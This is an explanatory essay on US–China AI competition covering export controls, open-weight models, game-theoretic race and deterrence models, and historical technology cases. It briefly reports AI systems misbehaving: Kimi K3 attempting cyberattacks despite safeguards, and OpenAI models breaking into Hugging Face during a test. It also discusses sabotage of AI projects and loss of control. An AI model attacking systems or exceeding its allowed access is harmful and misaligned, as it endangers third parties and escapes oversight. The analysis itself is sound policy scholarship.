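AI use is the hardest measure to compare across countries. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses did in 2025, but it leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population. Microsoft estimated only about 16% for China later that year, probably because it has little data on Chinese apps. It put the United States at 28% and the United Arab Emirates at 64%, so a country does not need its own frontier models to use AI heavily.

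China leads in installing industrial robots, with 54% of the world's new installations in 2024 according to the International Federation of Robotics, though many industrial robots contain little AI. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, also describes Chinese strength in physical uses of AI. This strength matters a great deal if, as some scholars argue, a country's power depends more on spreading a technology through its economy than on inventing it.

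### Open-weight models and leads that leak

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and good. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington had already debated and decided against a ban on open models.

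Price explains much of the appeal of open models. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. A company that wants routine code or a customer-service chatbot may not find the difference worth the higher price.

Knowledge also flows towards China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. They argue that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers who learn from American models would then have less to learn from, so China might catch up more slowly than its current pace suggests. Nobody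 has measured how large the American part is.

A state that leads by a few months has little time to use its advantage or prepare for misuse before others get similar capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### Export controls

The main American tool for keeping the lead is export controls, which restrict the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules on chips have changed direction several times:

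1. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for chips of similar speed. Nvidia designed slower versions for China.
2. In October 2023 it caught those versions with a new threshold, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20.
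3. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. It allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.
4. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, with over six times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped the volume at half of American sales.

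An H200 licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone to buy, and Chinese officials at first discouraged their companies from doing so.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses a gap in earlier rules, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, whereas frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. The rule also formally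 repeals most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

There is good evidence that the export controls reduce Chinese compute. China's share of compute is little more than half its share of chips, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. The effect on models is much less certain. Epoch's record of the gap begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Assessments also change quickly. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that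 Chinese advances had left American policy at a crossroads. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's lag at up to nine months and attributed it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If both measures took effect at once, it is impossible to tell from the size of the lag which of them worked.

The November rule will also be hard to judge because, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department did not say how much computing power restricted users had been renting abroad. The controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to support their own chip makers, which could leave Washington with less leverage by the 2030s.

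### Who commands the capability?

A US company's AI models do not belong to the government, although national totals count them as if they did. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

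The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any developer that can update or restrict its model has that ability. The government showed that it could punish a supplier, but in doing so it lost the use of a leading American model.

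In a gentler request in December, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Intelligence agencies normally hope to find such weaknesses before anyone else, but in this case two private companies found them first.

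The American government probably has stronger legal powers than it used in December, and it might use them in an emergency. China's government has more ways to pressure its companies and faces no independent courts. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Officials would find it harder to watch dozens of developers than three.

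### What middle powers hold

Most states must get frontier AI from an American company or download a Chinese model. A few states own something that the United States and China cannot easily replace.

| Holder | Asset | Limit on its use as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | The machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in exports |
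| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, and the packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips | Taiwan depends on American support against China, which claims the island |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory in AI chips | It relies on an American alliance and also has factories in China |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Cheap energy, land and capital for data centres | They need American licences for the chips |
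| Britain | Google DeepMind's London laboratory | An American company owns it |

An asset gives a country influence only if the country can bear the consequences of refusing a great power. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because of American pressure. Withholding them from chip makers that supply the United States would be much riskier. The Gulf states have bargained more freely because American companies want their electricity and money, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi is of little use to either side without Nvidia chips.

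Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have more influence in a coalition of democracies than alone, since no one can make a leading AI chip without all three. Malaysia and Singapore are in a weaker position. They host data centres that serve Chinese customers, and in November a US rule changed whom those data centres could serve.

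## Formal models of AI races, preventive attack and deterrence

A state a few months behind in AI would not normally find the gap worth a war. It could if the leader were about to make its superiority permanent, because the trailing state would have to act soon or accept whatever terms the leader set later. Game theorists study such choices with formal models, which assign each outcome a value for each state and work out what each would do if it expected the other to choose what was best for itself. The values are assumptions, so the models are most useful for finding out which assumption a conclusion depends on.

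### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. A state that expects to decline may then prefer a preventive attack, using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

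Suppose that states A and B divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability 0.7, the winner keeps everything in both periods, and the war reduces each side's total by 0.1. Both states care only about their expected total and value the two periods equally. A's expected total from fighting in the first period is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, and B's is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5.

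If they stay at peace, the most B can give A today is everything, which is worth 1. What B can credibly offer for tomorrow depends on how far A's strength will fall:

- If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting tomorrow and will accept no less. That leaves 0.4 for A, whose total of 1.4 is better than the 1.3 it expects from war. A bargain is possible.
- If A's chance will fall to 0.05, B could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting tomorrow. That leaves only 0.15 for A, whose total of 1.15 is worse than war, so A attacks.

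The dividing line is a future strength of 0.2 for A. Even when A's strength will fall to 0.05, both states would prefer some deals to war. If A received 0.7 in each period, for example, it would have 1.4 in total and B would have 0.6, and each would be better off than if they fought. But A knows today that B, once strong, would not settle for 0.3 when a war would bring it 0.85.

A, the declining state, attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, as Fearon stresses, and not because it expects B to invade. Both states know every number in the example, so they agree about their strength, and better information would not prevent the attack. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September might stop a war over a misread accident, but it would not help with a commitment problem.

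The security dilemma differs from the mechanism in Fearon's argument. One state arms to protect itself, and its rival arms in response because it cannot tell whether the motive is defensive. Reassurance can help because the problem comes at least partly from uncertainty about motives. In Fearon's argument, each state understands the other's motives perfectly but still cannot rely on its promises. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI probably involves both mechanisms.

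Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that bargaining fails when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two states together save by not fighting. In the example, they save 0.2. What B could get by force rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if A's strength falls to 0.3, and to 0.85 if it falls to 0.05, so only the second shift is large enough to make bargaining fail. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, since states may be able to bargain through a long decline in small steps. The risk of war therefore depends partly on Bostrom's question of whether AI will pass human level in weeks or years.

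The losses from fighting also matter. In the example, A would stop preferring war to a fall to 0.05 if each side lost 0.175 by fighting instead of 0.1. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. But nuclear powers that fought each other would lose far more than is at stake in most disputes, so both have a strong reason to avoid war. Attacks that would cause smaller losses, such as a covert cyberattack on a data centre, are much easier to imagine.

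Fearon mentions one remedy, in which the rising state limits or shares its new strength. European powers used to do this by letting their rivals gain territory as compensation. An American president who offered China the best American models would face objections at home. The history of past power transitions can show how often declining states have actually attacked, and Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the First World War.

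### How races erode safety

Race models describe how much safety competitors will give up to finish first, and leave out attacks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

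A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three different states of knowledge. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

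| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity always increases the risk of disaster, as does adding teams in this table. More surprisingly, knowledge can also increase the risk. With two teams and enmity 1, if neither team knows how capable it is, each would lose at least as much as it gained by cutting safety, so both stay safe. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety, but a weak team can win only when its rival is weak too. If each knows both teams' capabilities, a strong team also cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster.

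Hiding progress does not always make an AI race safer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, with no room for luck in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, openness reduces the danger because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

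Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The case fits their model well, but they chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the cases do not test the model.

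Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against hype, because a state that wrongly believes a small lead will decide everything gains a reason to cut corners on safety. Public talk of superintelligence can therefore make a race more dangerous if people hear mainly that the winner takes all. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins sends that message, but Sanders's warning about a machine beyond anyone's control does not.

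In the basic versions of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which a careless loser can cause one. The states then choose even less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. That version better fits the events of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Several of their leaders dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes are near the frontier, but a test that goes wrong can do harm even in a programme that is behind.

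### When sharing safety methods helps

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how sharing AI safety methods with a rival could backfire. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version that is fairly safe, or use the most powerful version it can build. Making the powerful version safer reduces the harm from each use, but it also tempts states to use it sooner.

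In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the powerful version carries an 18% risk of disaster per use, waiting can be the best choice for the state behind. At 16%, both states always use the most powerful version they have, so the lower risk per use makes the race more likely to end in disaster.

Sharing is more likely to help when the improvement is large, or when the rivals are hostile enough to use the dangerous version anyway. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent hopes for is less likely to backfire, because a test can give a government a reason to wait.

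*Safety Not Guaranteed* also qualifies the idea that close races are the most dangerous. A hostile state that is behind, but capable enough to have a chance, may gamble because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can be more careful. This is a problem for American policy, because export controls that hold China back by several months might keep it behind but still capable enough to gamble. A state that is very far behind tends to give up, but no estimate puts China's models that far behind.

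In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the UN's nuclear agency, Stafford and Trager propose a trade in which the leading state shares some of its technological discoveries and the state behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of the technological gap between them.

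### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In these race models, a state can stop its rival only by finishing first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a policy Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, adds the option of threatening sabotage. They argue that rivals would carry out the threat because no promise of good behaviour by the leader would reassure them. A leader expecting this would not try to finish first. Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default condition between AI powers, but they offer no formal model of it.

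*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Despite its similar name, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear mutual assured destruction because a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They also think sabotage is feasible, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile.

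In the two-period example, sabotage would let A stop B's rise and lose less than it would in a war. The smaller loss makes A's threat of sabotage believable, but it also makes A more likely to carry it out.

Critics doubt that states could see the AI projects they are supposed to sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and the public didn't know about the models that broke into Hugging Face until the incident. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM includes proposals for transparency and verification. In doing so they concede a good deal, because deterrence is not the default condition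 if it needs rivals to admit inspectors.

Another objection is that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, fully autonomous AI research. They also think a red line can be vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But a blackout is easy to notice, while outsiders cannot see what share of a laboratory's research is done by machines, and that share can rise gradually. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI was helping to build its successors, and no rival could have identified the day that began.

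Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND fear that a state would attack too early on bad intelligence. They add that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to stop under pressure would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence and cooperation to racing, but they argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM would become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working and only missile strikes remained.

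The security dilemma makes escalation even more likely. A government might protect its data centres to support a bid for dominance or to keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model, and its rival cannot easily tell which. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid protection that could look like a drastic escalation, but a model left easy to sabotage is probably also easy to steal.

Governments may also react too slowly for deterrence to work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that deterrence needs a red line, a level of progress that rivals can detect in time to intervene. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that in most projections this takes months or years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier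 line would give rivals more time, but it would also forbid a wider range of useful AI, so the leading state would have more reason to cross it.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical for other reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think autonomous research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. MAIM therefore depends on AI improving fast enough to give one state a decisive lead, but slowly enough for its rivals to notice and respond. Nobody knows whether there will be a period when both conditions hold, or how long it would last.

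### When both states prefer restraint

Changing one assumption can turn a race into a situation where both states would rather hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that joint restraint is worth 0.7 to each state, winning with a superintelligence that stays under control is worth 1, a rival's controlled victory is worth 0.2, and loss of control is worth 0 to both. If both states race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let r be the chance that the winner loses control of its system.

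| Choices | A's expected result if r = 10% | A's expected result if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only A races | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Only B races | 0.18 | 0.10 |

When r is 10%, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.54, although both would have preferred the 0.70 from joint restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison that RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon put in the title of their 2025 report on the race to artificial general intelligence. When r is 50%, A prefers to hold back if it expects B to do the same, but would still race if it expected B to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at r = 30%, where racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint.

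In a prisoner's dilemma both states want to cheat, so an agreement must include a way to detect and punish cheating. In a stag hunt each state only needs confidence that the other will hold back. Fearon thinks two states should be able to build that confidence easily by talking. That may be too optimistic in the case of AI, because each government must also know how dangerous the other believes AI to be. If Washington puts r at 50% but thinks Beijing puts it at 10%, it will expect Beijing to race and will race too. One government's alarm is therefore not enough for restraint, and evidence of danger that both governments trust would help more than a stronger warning from either.

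Extreme hostility can also prevent restraint. A leader who preferred disaster to a rival's victory would join a race even if joining made disaster certain. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this preference by limiting enmity to 1, and Stafford and colleagues exclude it by assuming that disaster is worse than losing. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials may tolerate a serious risk of losing control of AI if they cannot bear to fall behind.

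Real states choose repeatedly, so they can respond when a rival breaks an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose research creates a shared risk of disaster and who can agree to pace it. A firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Information about rivals therefore reduces the danger in this model, although it increased the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that model could not make agreements, so they could use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide when to gamble. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would shorten the delay, if rivals believed the evaluators' reports.

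The table above treats r as fixed, but racing probably increases it. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capability stays below the level its developer can handle. A developer in a hurry has less time for safety research at each level and may be unable to stop when it reaches the limit. This argument is weaker if researchers need to work with powerful models to learn how to control them, as Amodei believed in 2023.

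Researchers cannot derive r from an equation, and they disagree widely about its value. A government could pick a value that justifies what it already wanted to do. The 42% in the race model likewise depends on chosen inputs and is not a forecast of disaster.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell drops this assumption in one example, where a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country because victory would help the faction stay in office. In the United States, companies mostly choose the level of AI safety, which the models treat as the state's choice. A president who promised China joint restraint would need a law, or the companies' consent, to keep the promise.

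## Historical cases of technology and the ranking of great powers

In past industrial revolutions, the country that led in a new technology did not always gain the most. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, and Japan led it in memory chips in the 1980s, yet the United States came out of both periods with the stronger economy. In race models, by contrast, whoever finishes first gets most of the prize. If AI resembles these earlier technologies, a lead of a few months in AI models may matter less than how well hospitals and factories use them.

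### Two explanations of how countries rise

The older explanation is that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries of its time, which political scientists call leading sectors. Cotton textiles are the usual example for Britain around 1800. Firms that invent a product can sell it abroad at high prices until foreigners learn to make it, and the profits pay for more research and eventually for warships. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, who traced dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will fund its best laboratories and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. American controls on chip exports are based in large part on the same idea.

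Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest wins the competition among great powers. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves over time and finds uses almost everywhere, but each industry first has to adapt its own machines and habits to it. That work needs far more competent engineers than any country has geniuses. Ding therefore cares most about schools and training that teach many people ordinary engineering skills in a standard form. Productivity then rises across the economy, and over the following decades the country can turn its wealth into military strength.

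The electrification of factories illustrates why this takes so long. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview with the European think tank ECIPE, Ding describes three stages. Factories first ran all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners then installed electric motors that each drove a group of machines, with little change to the building. The large gains came only when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then rearrange the whole factory. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. Ding estimates that about four decades passed between the electric dynamo and gains across the economy.

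Historians can check which explanation fits better by looking at when growth came and which industries it came from. If leading sectors decide the ranking of great powers, growth should follow soon after the great inventions and come mainly from one or two industries. Ding expects growth to come decades later and across many industries.

Microsoft and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, have both taken an interest in his argument, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

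### Britain, about 1780 to 1840

Britain overtook France and the Netherlands during the first industrial revolution. The leading-sector explanation seems to fit this case well, because British inventors produced the spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's steam engine in the 1760s, and cotton goods made up about half of British exports by 1830.

The timing fits less well, because industrial output and total factor productivity (the part of output that extra workers and equipment cannot explain) began their steep rise only decades after those inventions, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. Ding attributes Britain's rise to iron machinery that spread through many trades, and to the unusually large number of British mechanics who could build, repair and adapt it. Mechanics' institutes and local societies taught them in evening lectures. But most of the institutes opened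 in the 1820s or later, so they can account for only the last part of Britain's rise.

Some historians instead attribute that rise to cheap coal. Ding told ECIPE that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, but still used the machines less. That is a fair reply about the Netherlands, though he makes the point less firmly about France. A bigger difficulty is that Britain led in both invention and use, so only the timing distinguishes an explanation based on invention from one based on use.

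### The United States overtakes Britain, 1870 to 1913

The second industrial revolution is a better test because the countries that invented the technology were not the ones that gained most from it. Germany produced over 80% of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913, and ambitious American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. The estimates of income per head below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, with Britain set at 100 in each year.

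| Country | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100 | 100 |
| United States | 77 | 108 |
| Germany | 58 | 74 |

Ding gives most of the credit to American machine tools, which let factories make standard, interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. In chemistry, he similarly points to American universities such as MIT, which taught chemical engineering as a general discipline made up of processes that many industries share, like crystallisation. Their graduates took these methods into oil refining and food preservation, while Germany kept its lead in dyes.

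The table supports Ding on the ranking, because Germany never caught up with Britain. But German income per head nearly doubled over the period, and American income grew only slightly faster. Leadership in chemicals may have helped Germany a great deal without being enough to close the gap. The United States also had more people, more land and a bigger home market, which made it worthwhile to build specialised machines. Electricity came too late to explain much of the American rise, since its main effect on factories came after 1913.

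### Japan, 1980s and 1990s

In the late 1980s, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips and dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But the United States stayed ahead. Its firms adopted computers across the economy, including in services such as retail and finance, and its productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to America's larger pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

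Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, find this case especially persuasive because the leading-sector explanation predicted a change of leader that never came. Their review is part of a published exchange, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In the same exchange, David Kang of the University of Southern California argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had too few people and its politicians would not make the reforms it needed. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019.

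Kang says that Japan had about a third of America's population in the 1990s. Ding's figure of about half is correct, since the United States then had some 250 million people. Ding also replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total economy at 71%. These two figures must be based on different prices, because half the people with 85% of the income per head would make Japan's economy only about 42% as large as America's. The 71% presumably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s, so Kang is closer to the truth about Japan's size.

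Ding, however, cares mainly about productivity, and Japan came close on that measure before it fell back. The case is good evidence that strength in leading sectors is not enough to overtake a rival, but weaker evidence that slow diffusion held Japan back, because its property and stock markets also collapsed around 1990 and its population was ageing.

### Ding's statistical test and his reviewers' objections

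Ding told ECIPE that he started with the historical cases and found that the evidence did not fit the standard story. He therefore built his theory partly from the cases that now support it, so those cases cannot fully test it. In one chapter of his book, Ding compares a larger group of countries and finds that those with broader training in software engineering also made more use of computers.

This extends the evidence beyond great powers, but only for the theory's first link, from skills to diffusion. It does not test whether diffusion changes the ranking of states. Rich countries tend to have both good universities and many computers, so even the first link may partly reflect wealth.

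Drezner, whose line about near-monopolies summarizes the older view, now thinks scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. His main objection to Ding's theory is that it works in hindsight, but nobody can be sure in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose, so it is hard to know where to invest. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess from patents by counting how many fields use a given technology's vocabulary. That method seems good enough for AI, which already has users in most industries.

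It is harder to say which institutions a country needs. Wei and Solingen complain that Ding recognises good training systems mostly by their results. Ding accepts that he does not specify the right design, and notes that it has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. Drezner adds that the theory leaves out politics. In reply, Ding suggests one political obstacle. The few firms that gain a lot from protecting their industry have a much better reason to lobby than the many people who each gain a little from the spread of a technology.

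Wei and Solingen also doubt that a country's own institutions alone can explain its rise. For decades the United States let its technology flow to China, and a government can still put up barriers against a technology it dislikes. A dispute over Taiwan's chip factories could slow the spread of AI everywhere, even in countries that have trained many engineers.

The historian Victor Seow asks in the exchange how governments would measure successful adoption, since officials and managers like to exaggerate it. Ding himself gives the example of Chinese hospitals' announcements that they had "integrated" DeepSeek's model, which he dismisses as publicity stunts.

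### Cost and organisation in military technology

Wealth does not automatically become military power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that which armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much their organisation must change. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Forces that experiment and define their task broadly change more easily than older forces with a fixed idea of their job.

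Expensive innovations tend to favour states that are already rich. Innovations that disrupt careers and habits can let a newer force overtake an older one, even when the older force had the invention first. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. Between the wars, the air force controlled the navy's planes, and many admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. By 1941, Japan and the United States had gone further than Britain in using carriers as an independent striking force.

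A state that cannot afford an innovation, or cannot reorganise to use it, can ally with a state that has it or look for a cheap way to counter it.

Training a frontier AI model costs more than most states can afford, so only a few countries will have the best models. Cost will do little to keep other countries from the next best, because anyone can download an open-weight model that is some months behind. Among the armed forces that have a good model, the larger differences will probably come from how willing they are to reorganise around it.

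### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Britain already had the world's largest navy in 1906 when it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made the rest of its fleet look obsolete. *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on earlier British battleships, and its turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most rivals. Naval planners soon stopped counting the older ships as first-rate, and Britain lost the most because it had far more of them than any other country.

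Germany could now compete from a much better position. It had almost no hope of matching Britain's dozens of ships from the 1890s, but it started only one ship behind in the new type.

The Admiralty went ahead with *Dreadnought* partly because its older ships would have become obsolete even if it had waited. The American navy was already designing a ship with only big guns, and Japan had begun one. By moving first, Britain chose when the competition restarted and could use its main remaining advantage, the world's fastest shipyards. Portsmouth finished *Dreadnought* in about 14 months. The first German equivalent entered service in October 1909, nearly three years later, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships, which took until 1914.

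When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Britain had kept first place, but by a smaller margin than before and at enormous expense. Both navies still used their older ships for lesser jobs throughout the war.

Brazil bought two dreadnoughts from British yards and had its first in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had one. That November the crews mutinied against flogging and turned the guns towards Rio de Janeiro. Brazil could afford modern battleships but still disciplined its sailors as navies had in an earlier century. This is very close to Horowitz's point that adopting a major military innovation takes organizational change as well as money.

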